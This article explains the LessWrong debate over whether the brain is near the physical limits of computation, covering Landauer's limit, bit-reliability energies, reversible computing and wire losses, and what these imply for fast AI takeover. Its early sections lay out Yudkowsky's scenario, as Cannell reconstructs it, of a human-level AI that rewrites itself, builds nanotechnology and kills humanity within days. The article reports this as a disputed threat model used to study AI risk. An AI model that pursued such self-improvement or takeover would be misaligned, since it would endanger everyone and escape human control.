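# The LessWrong Dispute over Brain Efficiency and Fast AI Takeover

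## What was claimed, and how did the dispute unfold?

Between January 2022 and July 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued over how close the human brain comes to the physical limits of efficient computation. Jacob Cannell, a programmer, started the dispute with a long post, *Brain Efficiency* (2022), in which he argued that the brain is close to those limits. He later concluded that an AI that had only just reached human level would have little room for quick improvement, so it could not far surpass humans within days and then kill them all with molecular machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder and the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably wipe out humanity, had long warned of something like that sequence. Writers on the forum call the sudden rise a hard takeoff, or "foom".

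Cannell wrote as an engineer who, by his own account, had spent years on neuroscience, deep learning (training large artificial neural networks) and programming graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run those networks. A former colleague recalled in the comments that they had worked together on the project that became Vast.ai, a GPU rental business. Cannell set out to refute a claim that takes up a few lines of a much longer essay by Yudkowsky.

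### The half-a-million figure

Yudkowsky's December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, written mostly as an imaginary dialogue, mainly explained why he thought Ajeya Cotra's method of forecasting AI was hopeless. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra, one of its researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises, used the brain's computing power as a yardstick and gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052.

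He argued that someone who understood minds could build one as capable as a human's that used less computation than the brain does. Chips can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while a typical neuron can perform a couple of hundred at most, and some tasks take far less computation when done in sequence. He added that biology is "simply not that efficient", especially at complicated abilities that evolved recently.

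Yudkowsky's example of efficient biology was ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells burn as fuel. It may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire another fast spike. According to the passage Cannell quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), this pumping makes the brain roughly half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics would allow at its temperature. The brain's software is younger than its neurons, and Yudkowsky expected it to be less than 1% efficient too.

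Cannell and most of the commenters refer to the half-million figure as "six orders of magnitude" (factors of ten), though it is a little under that. The passage doesn't include a calculation for the figure, which mattered because much of the later argument was about which limit Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The limit, and two kinds of computer

The usual candidate is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who published the idea in 1961. To erase a bit is to put a memory element into a standard state whatever it held before, so that two possible pasts lead to one present. The laws of physics do not let the distinction between those pasts vanish. It has to pass into the surroundings as disorder, which means heat, and the least possible amount is

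E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often prefer electronvolts for such small amounts (one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt), and in that unit the limit is about 0.0185. Adding two 32-bit numbers, keeping a 32-bit answer and throwing the inputs away erases 32 bits, so it must release at least 32 times as much.

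Cannell gives the brain a power budget of 10 watts and perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, where a synaptic operation is the work a synapse does when a spike arrives. Each operation then uses about 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 34 million times the energy needed to erase a single bit. This ratio, based on Cannell's own figures, is larger than Yudkowsky's. But the ratio alone doesn't settle anything, because a synaptic operation involves much more than erasing one bit, and someone has to estimate how much more.

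Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, which a computer does not have to do. Today's chips erase information constantly. They charge a wire to signal a one and drain it to signal a zero, and the energy of the signal ends up as heat. The brain does much the same with ions. Computers that work this way are called conventional, or irreversible. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and would recover most of the energy in its signals. In principle, its heat per operation could be made arbitrarily close to zero.

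Nobody has built a useful large reversible computer. In a summary of his claims that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel included in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell said such a machine would be large, slow and sensitive to noise. It would have to keep its intermediate results instead of discarding them, and it would accumulate small errors that a conventional machine erases at every step. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records Wolpert's view that statistical physicists pay little attention to logically reversible computing because they consider it a non-starter.

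Wolpert also thought the brain's huge energy use gave grounds to presume that evolution had highly optimised it. Jess Riedel, another physicist who spoke to Open Philanthropy, considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). These views are compatible, because the brain may be about as efficient as cells can make it and still use far more energy than Landauer's limit, which takes no account of cells. A fair part of the LessWrong dispute comes from confusing these two standards of efficiency.

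### What Cannell concluded in 2022

*Brain Efficiency* is about conventional computers only. Cannell concluded that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine" could be under three constraints: 10 watts of power, a surface that has to shed about a kilowatt per square metre, and a lifetime of some ten billion moments of experience to learn from. He estimated that its energy efficiency is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He acknowledged that the brain is ten to a hundred times larger than physics requires and a million times slower than a digital chip, but argued that cooling explains much of the size and that running slowly is a sensible way to use 10 watts. He claimed only that the evidence on the brain's circuits and its use of data fits high efficiency. He left out the quality of the algorithms that a brain learns during its life.

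Cannell argued that brain efficiency matters to AI risk because it affects how much chips can still improve after AI matches the brain. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, chips can improve another millionfold after that point. He equated this with perhaps two decades of Moore's law, the long trend of ever denser and cheaper chips. (A millionfold is twenty doublings, so he was assuming one a year. At the older pace of one every two years, it would take four decades.) An AI that could do chip research might make those gains much faster, producing a hard takeoff. If the brain is already near the limits, engineers will have used up most of the available improvement just by catching up with it, leaving the AI little room to improve chips further.

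He thought 2021 GPUs were only one or two orders of magnitude from their energy limits, so he believed we live in this second world. He also expected AI in such a world to be brain-like, because brains would be what efficient intelligence looks like. He urged people who want benevolent AI to "immediately drop everything and learn how brains work".

Both main complaints appeared in the comments under this first post. One reader called the model of energy loss in wires "non-physical". Others accepted the physics, at least for the sake of argument, and asked why energy should matter when electricity is so cheap. The discussion stayed fairly quiet until Cannell used the thesis to criticize Yudkowsky by name.

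### Four assumptions and a chain

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell reconstructs what he calls the classic doom model. He attributes four background assumptions to Yudkowsky:

1. The brain is inefficient hardware, in energy and in other measures that bear on how much intelligence a dollar buys.
2. The mind is inefficient software, a "kludgy mess of spaghetti-code". Cannell traces this to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described the mind as a collection of special-purpose mechanisms.
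3. There is enormous room for improvement in both software and hardware, the latter especially through strong nanotechnology: artificial molecular machines, of the kind the engineer Eric Drexler proposed, that build things atom by atom and copy themselves.
4. Human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and an AI design is something like a random draw from the whole space, so it will almost certainly be alien.

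Under these assumptions, a team builds a human-level AI, which repeatedly rewrites its own source code and becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient. It then works out strong nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or even hours. Cannell replies that if the first two assumptions fail, the AI has little to improve, and that if the fourth fails, doom is not the default outcome however fast the AI rises. Brain efficiency has no bearing on the fourth assumption. Against that one, he argues that training language models on human writing amounts to copying human thought, though he grants that this alone does not make an AI safe.

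Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky's argument does not rely on the assumptions in Cannell's reconstruction. He wrote that more room at the bottom is one of many ways for AI to become much smarter than people, and that a superintelligence could simply build "a brain the size of a factory". Another commenter said that Yudkowsky surely does not think an AI can change the thermodynamics of its chips by editing its code. Cannell asked in reply where the many orders of magnitude of improvement come from, then. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that they come first from better software and then from new hardware, probably through nanotechnology, and he takes the remark about the brain's thermodynamics as support for the hardware part.

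That reading explains why Cannell's argument starts with the energy of a single bit and ends with the fate of humanity. He first argues that, because of noise, a conventional machine must use well over the Landauer minimum to make a bit reliable. For wiring, he borrows a model from the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov that divides a device into tiles about a nanometre across, and he counts the energy of one reliable bit for every tile a signal crosses. On this model, the brain's fibres need up to about a watt. He then turns to synapses. If a synapse does the work of a multiplication at roughly 8-bit precision, using noisy charge carriers, it needs about 100,000 of them, and all the brain's synapses together need between a tenth of a watt and one watt. Since he puts the brain's total power at 10 watts, these estimates leave room for roughly a tenfold saving.

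Cannell argued that making a brain smaller or faster would not get around this, because of heat. A smaller brain has to shed the same heat through less surface area, and a brain that ran a thousand times faster would draw 10 kilowatts.

Cannell argues that nanotechnology wouldn't allow a leap beyond the machines people already know how to build, because living cells copy DNA and rearrange matter for close to the least possible energy, which leaves a designer of molecular robots little to gain. Ordinary chip factories need months or years to deliver new hardware. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that a vastly better learning method is also unlikely to turn up suddenly, because evolution and human researchers searched separately for good methods and arrived at the same ones. On this argument, an AI can't take over in a week because it has no fast route to better hardware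 or software.

Cannell acknowledged in the comments that these links are not equally strong, calling the software argument "softer and less quantitative" than the hardware one. He at first described a fast foom as "unlikely", and the post now reads "possible but unlikely". He doesn't regard AI as safe, but he expects that if it ends humanity, it will do so slowly, by outcompeting people economically.

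He still has a heavy burden because, as a commenter put it, "It only takes one loophole." His argument requires every fast route to be closed, so a single open one would be enough for his critics.

### From April to July 2023

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* was posted just after midnight UTC on 24 April 2023. Eight hours later, a pseudonymous reader, DaemonicSigil (2023), had posted a rebuttal, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which addressed only the physics of energy. DaemonicSigil argued that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one or representing it reliably. Cannell's other energy requirements might be real, DaemonicSigil wrote, but they are engineering limits that a future inventor or AI could find a way around, and calling them thermodynamic makes them seem more certain than they are.

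Cannell answered that he had only ever meant conventional computers, "the kind that humans know how to build now", and that almost nobody was working on reversible ones. When another commenter said that his shorthand was still misleading, he agreed that he ought to write "limits for conventional computation". This concession matters a lot to anyone who had read the headline claim as a law of nature, but it matters less if the question is what an AI could do in its first week on ordinary GPUs, which Cannell maintained had been the question all along.

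On 26 April Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by *Brain Efficiency* and puzzled that so few people discussed it, offered the $250 prize for a serious check of its technical claims. The thread below the offer became the main place where people debated the physics, and the objection about pumping ions was raised again there in more detail.

Cannell's follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, appeared within eight hours of the prize. It distinguishes two things Yudkowsky could have meant. If he meant that the brain is a million times worse than a machine that makes no ridiculous sacrifices in size or speed, Cannell thinks he is wrong. If he meant that it is a million times worse than an ideal reversible computer, Cannell agrees with him but thinks the remark doesn't support the doom argument. Cannell thought the first reading more likely, since Yudkowsky blames the ion pumps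 and never mentions reversible computing. An older text by Yudkowsky supports that reading. It says that neurons give off about a million times the minimum heat, and that it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without reversible or quantum computing. But Cannell's two readings leave out a machine that erases bits as conventional ones do and still recovers much of its signal energy, which is roughly what DaemonicSigil had described.

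Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, exchanged fifteen comments with Cannell in the prize thread and gave up, still confused about Cannell's position. On 21 June, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023), he argued that Cannell's minimum energy for wires is not a fundamental limit. He added that he did not think the question matters for whether AI destroys humanity.

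The contest ended on 24 July. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel announced four winners, including DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. He also reported that he had given a talk on Cannell's view but had since become "much more skeptical" of it.

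## How much energy does a reliable bit need?

Cannell's estimates start from the energy a machine needs to protect one bit from thermal noise. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), but *Brain Efficiency* assumes about 1 eV for a highly reliable bit, roughly fifty times as much, and 0.1 eV for a less reliable one. Cannell uses these two values in his figures for wires, chips and synapses, so an error in them would affect much of the argument.

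### Noise, barriers and error rates

A computer stores a bit in something with two stable states, such as an electron that can sit in either of two wells with a ridge between them. The surrounding atoms constantly jostle the electron, and now and then a jolt carries it over the ridge and flips the bit. In statistical mechanics, the chance that a particle has an extra energy E at temperature T falls in proportion to exp(−E/kT). For a barrier of height E, the chance of an accidental crossing is therefore roughly

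p = exp(−E/kT),

and the barrier needed for a chosen error rate is

E = kT ln(1/p).

At 300 kelvin, kT is 0.0259 eV. Each tenfold cut in the error rate requires another 0.06 eV, so once the barrier is a few tenths of an electronvolt high, making the bit more reliable takes fairly little extra energy.

Cannell gave error rates for three energies. They don't quite match the formula:

| Barrier energy | Energy in units of kT | Error rate from the formula | Cannell's figure |
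|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 eV | 3.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 eV | 38.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²⁵ |

The first two figures are close enough for a rough argument, but the third, from a footnote, is too small by a factor of more than a hundred million. Cannell may have divided by kT ln 2 instead of kT, which would give about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, though the same mistake doesn't reproduce his other two figures. He used the third figure to estimate that a GPU built from single-electron transistors at about 1 volt would make two errors a month. With ten billion transistors and a billion cycles a second, the formula gives roughly a hundred errors a second.

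The correction helps Cannell's argument. A chip that really achieved an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ would need barriers of about 1.5 eV, so if a machine has to dissipate the full barrier energy each time it handles a bit, Cannell's energy estimate is a little too low. The serious dispute is over whether a machine has to dissipate all of that energy.

### The sources for one electronvolt

Cannell cited four works for his bit energies, and he complained when DaemonicSigil discussed only one of them. In the oldest, a 1961 paper, Landauer derived his famous minimum and also analysed a particle in a double well, identifying three ways in which switching it can fail. One, which he called Boltzmann error, is the fraction of particles that noise leaves in the wrong well however long the switching lasts. This fraction shrinks exponentially as the energy gap between the wells grows. Landauer called his models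 "simple, but representative", and DaemonicSigil replied that a representative model doesn't set a limit for every possible device.

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, also used two wells and a barrier. They asked how low the barrier could be before the two states became indistinguishable. They set that point at a 50% chance of crossing the barrier, which gave a minimum height of kT ln 2. They added that a practical barrier must be much higher, or noise will keep producing false bits. Cannell concluded that the plain Landauer limit applies only to a bit that is useless because it has a 50% chance of error, or to one that is infinitely slow.

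The part about slowness is right, but the part about even odds conflates two quantities that both equal kT ln 2. Landauer's is the heat a machine must release when it loses a bit of information. The one in the two-well model is the height of a barrier that fails half the time. The barrier energy becomes heat only if the machine discards it. Zhirnov and colleagues assumed that it does, since they limited their analysis to irreversible computing.

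Cannell also cited a 2012 paper by Cavin, Paolo Lugli and Zhirnov, which he said derived a minimum workable bit energy of around 1 eV. Using the paper's model of the last generation of conventional chips, he estimated that a GPU could eventually hold a hundred times as many transistors as in 2021 but be only about three times as energy-efficient.

Michael Frank, an engineer who has spent much of his career on reversible computing, gave the clearest statement of the 1 eV figure in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005). He derived the formula above and put the practical minimum at about 1 eV, or 40 kT, because errors become too common for large computations below that energy. He argued that the minimum is the same whether the machine uses electrons, photons or molecules, and that error-correcting codes don't help because the extra bits use up whatever energy the codes save.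 This conflicts with Cannell's position, which relies on error correction to justify lower-energy signals of 0.1 eV in wires.

In a later remark that Cannell quoted to DaemonicSigil, Frank said any "reliable, irreversible device" at room temperature must dissipate about 1 eV per operation, "full stop, end of story". Cannell's number therefore had support from the specialist he relied on most. But Frank's claim was about irreversible devices, and the abstract of his 2005 paper describes the near-term limits on computers as "not truly fundamental".

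### Does the machine have to lose the energy?

DaemonicSigil's objection in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* relies on Frank's distinction between the energy a signal contains and the energy a machine loses when it changes the signal. In today's circuits, which clear a one by draining a charged wire, the two amounts are equal. Frank assumes they are equal when he derives the 1 eV floor. In his next section he drops the assumption and calls this the only loophole in the pessimistic argument.

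Frank compares energy recovery to the brakes of a hybrid car, which return some of the car's motion to the battery. In a circuit, the trick is to avoid sudden drops in voltage. If a charge Q drains steadily through a resistance R over a time t, the current is Q/t and the heat is

E = Q²R/t.

In adiabatic switching, taking twice as long to switch a bit halves the energy lost, with no lower bound on the loss. A high energy barrier doesn't prevent this and can even help, because errors caused by noise waste energy, and raising the signal energy makes them exponentially rarer. Frank calculates that a machine could in principle be very reliable while producing very little heat.

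Cannell answered that any conventional computer does lose all its signal energy, and that Frank's passages on recovery concern hypothetical reversible machines. He had a point about Frank's example, because the circuit can drain the wire gradually only by connecting it to a reference voltage that starts at the same level. To choose that voltage, the machine needs a separate record of whether the bit is a one or a zero. Erasure in Landauer's sense concerns a bit for which the machine has no such record.

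DaemonicSigil had tried to address that harder case in an earlier comment by erasing a hundred unknown bits together. A hundred bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. To force them all to zero, a machine has to use 100 kT ln 2 to outweigh the number of other patterns, plus about 50 kT to make success nearly certain. The 50 kT covers the whole batch, so each bit needs about 1.2 kT on average. Cannell replied that every bit needs its own deep well to survive noise, and that bits a machine can erase only a hundred at a time aren't really a hundred bits. He thought it very unlikely that a commenter had found an error in the physics literature. DaemonicSigil agreed that the literature wasn't wrong, and said it described a different quantity from the one in the calculation.

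### Lowering the wall before erasing

DaemonicSigil later returned to the problem by simulating a single bit. In the simulation, thermal noise makes a particle hop at random between a few states while an operator raises and lowers their energies on a fixed schedule. Raising a state's energy takes energy only when the particle is in that state. DaemonicSigil compared several procedures at a target error rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

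Erasing a bit in Landauer's double well, where the wall stays up throughout, took about 20 kT on average. The operator had to lift the particle nearly to the top of the wall if the bit was a one, and used no energy if it was a zero. Without a wall, erasure took 0.79 kT, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT, but noise would have scrambled the bit before anyone could compute with it.

DaemonicSigil's proposed procedure starts with a high wall and takes it down to erase the bit, since it no longer matters then if noise flips the bit. The operator then slowly raises one side until the particle has almost certainly moved to the other. This used 0.81 kT of energy, or about 0.02 eV, and took around 1,200 times the particle's characteristic hopping time, compared with 139 times for the version without a wall. DaemonicSigil thought a better schedule would shorten the process, and proposed running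 many erasing units in parallel to make up for the slow erasure.

Cannell first objected that 0.81 kT was an average over many attempts, whereas a computer must erase each bit reliably. DaemonicSigil answered that only the energy varied from one attempt to the next, and that each attempt failed with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Cannell's more serious objection was that a wall is made of particles sitting in deep wells, so moving it means pushing those particles out, which takes about 1 eV each. He thought lowering the wall only moved the energy use to a part of the machine that the simulation left out.

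DaemonicSigil replied that the wall moves the same way on every cycle, whatever the bit's value, so moving it creates no new information to erase. A spinning wheel with charges fixed to its rim could do this, slowing only as much as its interaction with the particle required. Landauer's procedure also depends on raising and lowering energies, so it would never finish if every such move required another 1 eV erasure. Cannell maintained that the wheel only moved bits and never erased them, and the exchange ended without agreement.

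Engineers had already debated this in print. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata*, analyzed a device that lowers its barrier before switching and found that it could dissipate very little power. Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on ‘Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata’*, objected that changing a barrier means charging or discharging a capacitor, and that the resistance in any real circuit turns some of the energy into heat.

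In his reply, Craig Lent compared resistance to friction in a heat engine. Every engine loses energy to friction, and a better design can always reduce that loss, but no design can beat the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics sets. He called resistive losses "inevitable but not fundamental". He wrote that the heat a device gives off at a useful speed has to be calculated for particular devices. He thought ordinary transistors might be too slow when switched this way, and had more hope for molecular devices.

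Cannell told DaemonicSigil that a way to erase a bit reliably and irreversibly using far less than 40 kT would be worth publishing. Another reader then reported that Robert Keyes and Landauer had published such a method in 1970, which also worked by raising and lowering a barrier. That is hard to reconcile with Cannell's claim that the physics literature mostly agreed with him.

Some procedures do have the kind of energy requirement he had in mind. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) describes cases in which the energy needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, and concludes that efficient, accurate machines need time-asymmetric procedures, whose steps would look different in reverse. DaemonicSigil's procedure seems to be time-asymmetric, since it takes the wall down before raising one side.

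Frank eventually joined the discussion and said his 1 eV remark was about conventional designs that discard the signal energy. He said more complicated erasure procedures could in theory get closer to kT ln 2, usually by taking longer. He warned that most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the control mechanism, which can be substantial, and that only a detailed study of a concrete device would be realistic. This satisfied DaemonicSigil, who had asked only whether reliable, low-energy erasure is physically possible. It is, so the factor of about fifty comes from a particular way of building computers, though nobody in the thread showed that a practical machine could avoid it.

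### The argument over "thermodynamic limit"

Thermodynamics has held up through every revolution in physics, so readers tend to treat claims that invoke it as nearly proven. For this reason, DaemonicSigil called Cannell's headline "misleading at best", even if Cannell's engineering judgements are correct.

The commenter who persuaded Cannell to narrow his wording had explained that the shorthand meant the brain is near the limit unless a person or an AI makes progress on reversible computing, which looks very hard and may be impossible. The commenter added that this longer version "doesn't pack the punch" of the short one.

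Cannell would concede only the change of wording. He rejected the charge that his case against Yudkowsky needed a limit on all computation. If someone warns that next week's nuclear test will set fire to the atmosphere, he said, it is enough to show that this bomb won't, without proving that no future technology ever could. Similarly, an AI rewriting its code on ordinary GPUs has no reversible hardware to run on.

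The comparison works for an AI that only rewrites its software, but less well for Cannell's 2022 argument, which used the brain's efficiency to estimate how much better hardware could become after AI reached human level. An AI that designs chips could try to recover signal energy, and the barrier formula doesn't predict how long that would take. Another commenter similarly argued that an AI slightly smarter than people would need only a much better hardware design. Cannell replied that, judging by his review of the engineering literature, such a leap was very unlikely in the near term. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about engineering, and the natural way to judge it is by the state of reversible computing.

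### Energy-recovering chips in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Cannell described reversible computing as roughly the field of "a single lone researcher and some grad students", meaning Frank. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Landauer himself had given up on the idea because a machine that never deleted anything would soon fill its memory with old records. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem by having the machine copy its answer and then run the computation backwards, which clears the records without erasing them.

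Frank was not the only person working on reversible computing in 2023. Vaire, a London startup developing reversible chips, began in 2021, according to Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. FirstPrinciples reports that Frank left Sandia National Laboratories to join Vaire in 2024. Vaire lists him as a senior scientist and lists a former leader of a reversible computing team at Intel Labs as a fellow.

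Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit that takes energy back from the logic and feeds it into the next clock cycle. In May 2025, *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the company's initial tests showed a 50% energy saving. When Vaire tested the chip that August, it drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

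The difference probably comes from which part of the chip the company measured. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River draws, those are savings of 44% and 29%. The adder's figure is the better guide because an adder computes something. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple, and would concentrate on the logic in its second chip.

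These savings are small compared with the factors in the LessWrong dispute. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023) cite an industry projection that the energy of a typical signal in conventional chips will stop falling at about 1,250 eV around 2030. That is over a thousand times Cannell's 1 eV minimum, so conventional chips may stop improving well before they reach it. Cutting the loss per signal to about 1 eV would then require recovering 99.9% of the energy, whereas Ice River's adder saves about 29%.

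Adiabatic switching also uses less energy at lower speeds. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. This follows from Frank's formula if she means energy per second, because each operation loses half as much energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two slow chips can then do the same work as one fast chip on half the power. The buyer has to pay for twice as many chips, but AI work divides well among them.

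A laboratory device has come much closer to the physical minimum. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. But it works at −269°C, and refrigeration uses up much of the energy it saves.

Vaire uses standard chip-making methods and, according to AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, aims to have production chips within this decade. In April 2026, Peddie still described Vaire's early chips as a proof of concept from a small team with seed funding.

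## Does sending a signal along a wire have a minimum energy cost?

Wiring fills most of a chip or a brain and uses a large share of its energy. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* models a chip's energy use as the sum of two main terms, one for switching transistors and one for sending data along wires. Cannell therefore needed a minimum energy for wires as well as for bits, and he derived one from his tile model in *Brain Efficiency*. Several physicists on LessWrong thought he had mistaken a feature of today's transistors for a limit on wires.

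Cannell illustrates the energy needed to move data with a GPU running a neural network as large as the brain. The network's connection weights take up about 10¹⁵ bits and are stored in memory chips some 3 centimetres from the processor. Real chip wires use up to about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) to carry one bit one millimetre. At that upper figure, fetching every weight once takes 3,000 joules, and doing so a hundred times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its weights in the synapses that use them and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, which Cannell estimates is about 10,000 times less data. GPUs reduce the energy needed by using each fetched weight on many inputs at once. The comparison depends only on how much energy wires use today, so it holds even if Cannell is wrong about the minimum.

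### One bit energy per nanometre

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiny computers, called tiles. Each tile takes a bit from its left-hand neighbour and passes it to the right. A tile still holds the previous bit when the new one arrives, so it has to overwrite the old bit, which erases it. On this view, each tile must use the energy of a reliable bit, E, or about 1 eV, every time a bit passes through.

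For the length of a tile he uses the electron's de Broglie wavelength, the distance over which an electron behaves as a wave. It is 1.23 nanometres for an electron with 1 eV of energy. The energy per unit of length is then

E / λ = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J / 1.23 nm ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nanometre.

Cannell rounds this to 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. For weaker signals of about 0.1 eV, with the resulting errors corrected, he gets about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. He found that published figures for real chip wires were in this range.

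He applies the same figure to the brain. At an average of 10 bits a second on each fibre, he estimates that the brain's wiring needs at least 1 watt for reliable signals, or about 0.1 watts if they are less reliable or less frequent. One watt implies a total length of

1 W / (10 bits/s × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm) = 10¹⁸ nm,

or a million kilometres, more than twice the distance to the Moon. That sounds absurd but is about right. Divided among one or two hundred trillion synapses, it leaves 5 to 10 micrometres of fibre for each, and synapses do sit a few micrometres apart along a typical axon in the cortex.

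The data rate looks less reliable. Cannell elsewhere assumes that a synapse acts about once every two seconds. Ten bits a second would then mean about twenty bits per spike, unless many spikes arrive without setting off the synapse. If the average fibre carries closer to one bit a second, the minimum drops to a tenth of a watt, even if the physics is right.

### The energy of charging a wire

The commenter who called the model "non-physical" looked for its formula in Cannell's references and couldn't find it. He then worked out the loss the way an electrical engineer would. A wire on a chip and the metal around it form an unintended capacitor, which transistors charge to the supply voltage V for a one and drain for a zero. Each time the wire switches, the energy that turns into heat is

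E = ½CV²,

where C is the capacitance, the charge the wire takes up per volt. The wire's resistance affects how long the switching takes but not how much energy is lost.

For the capacitance C, he assumed half that of an ideal coaxial cable (a wire inside a metal tube) whose insulation is as thick as the wire. That gave 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At 1 volt, the loss is about 65 femtojoules per millimetre, which he rounded to 70 and called a close match to Cannell's number. But he pointed out that his formula depends on the square of the voltage and is unrelated to the Landauer limit.

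One electron per volt per 1.23 nanometres is 1.30 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, the same capacitance Cannell's critic had just used. Cannell thought the chance of a coincidence was "essentially epsilon", and wrote that the number of correct predictions more or less proved his model in a Bayesian sense.

The agreement to two digits is a coincidence, because the critic guessed the wire's shape, and assuming thicker insulation would have given a different number. Electrostatics explains the rough agreement. A single electron's charge produces a potential of 1.44 volts at a distance of one nanometre in empty space. To bring a thin wire to about a volt, a circuit therefore has to put roughly one extra electron on each nanometre of it, whether or not there is any thermal noise. Assuming one electron per nanometre at 1 volt thus gives about the right energy for a wire at that voltage.

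Changing the voltage is a fairer test. At a tenth of a volt, ½CV² falls a hundredfold, to 0.65 femtojoules per millimetre, while Cannell's model gives about 10. At 10 millivolts, the formula gives 0.0065. On low voltages, Cannell argued that a bit needs about 1 eV however the wire represents it, so a wire at 10 millivolts would need a hundred electrons where a wire at 1 volt needs one. The critic replied that a circuit can spread its charge along the wire and doesn't need an electron on every segment. Cannell conceded this, but thought longer segments would need higher voltages to work reliably.

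His model also became more flexible during the argument. For thicker wires he replaced the 1-nanometre wavelength with the mean free path, the distance an electron travels between collisions, which is about 40 nanometres in copper. The bit energy could range from 0.02 to 1 eV, depending on how reliable the signal had to be. Together these choices let the model's estimates vary by a factor of about 2,000, so it isn't surprising that very different kinds of wire fell within that range.

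### Does every nanometre need its own bit?

DaemonicSigil thought the model was wrong to treat moving a bit as erasing it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives the example of a data-filled hard drive drifting through space. The drive carries its bits any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

Cannell accepted that what he called reversible links, such as light in a fibre, can move bits without a minimum energy loss. He argued that ordinary wires have to copy and erase bits because of noise. A tile that only moves a bit also passes on any noise it has picked up, whereas overwriting restores a clean one or zero each time. He cited a mathematical result by Siamak Taati that reversible cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update together) rapidly lose information about their starting state when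 noise disturbs them.

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes tested the idea on an imaginary cable. A thin wire runs down the middle of a metal tube ten times as wide, with a vacuum between them. Someone at one end raises the wire to 10 millivolts for a one or lowers it to minus 10 for a zero, and someone at the other end reads the voltage. The sender spends

½CV² = πε₀V²L / ln 10,

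where ε₀ is the electric constant and L the length. This is 0.0012 femtojoules per millimetre, some 60,000 times less than Cannell's model required. The thickness of the wire drops out of the formula, so the wire could be a nanometre wide as long as it still conducted. Byrnes asked which law of physics he had broken.

Cannell replied that if the calculation were right, an industry that works hard to save energy would already have wires like that. He also gave an argument that doesn't depend on electrons. A wire needs about 1 eV to deliver a reliable bit to its far end. If you divide the wire into two halves, the first has to deliver a bit to the second, so the total is at least 2 eV. If you divide it into quarters, the total is 4 eV, and so on down to the length of an electron wave.

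But the two halves of the wire don't hold separate bits. Copying has a minimum energy because two independent bits can be in four states (00, 01, 10 and 11), and copying one onto the other leaves only two (00 and 11). On a chip, a signal travelling at close to the speed of light crosses a tenth of a millimetre of wire in about a picosecond, while the transistor takes perhaps a hundred picoseconds to change the voltage. The voltage therefore rises and falls along the whole wire together, so the two halves always match and there are no extra states to eliminate. Byrnes said that, by Cannell's reasoning, flipping one bit of computer memory would take billions of erasures, one for each atom in the plate that stores it.

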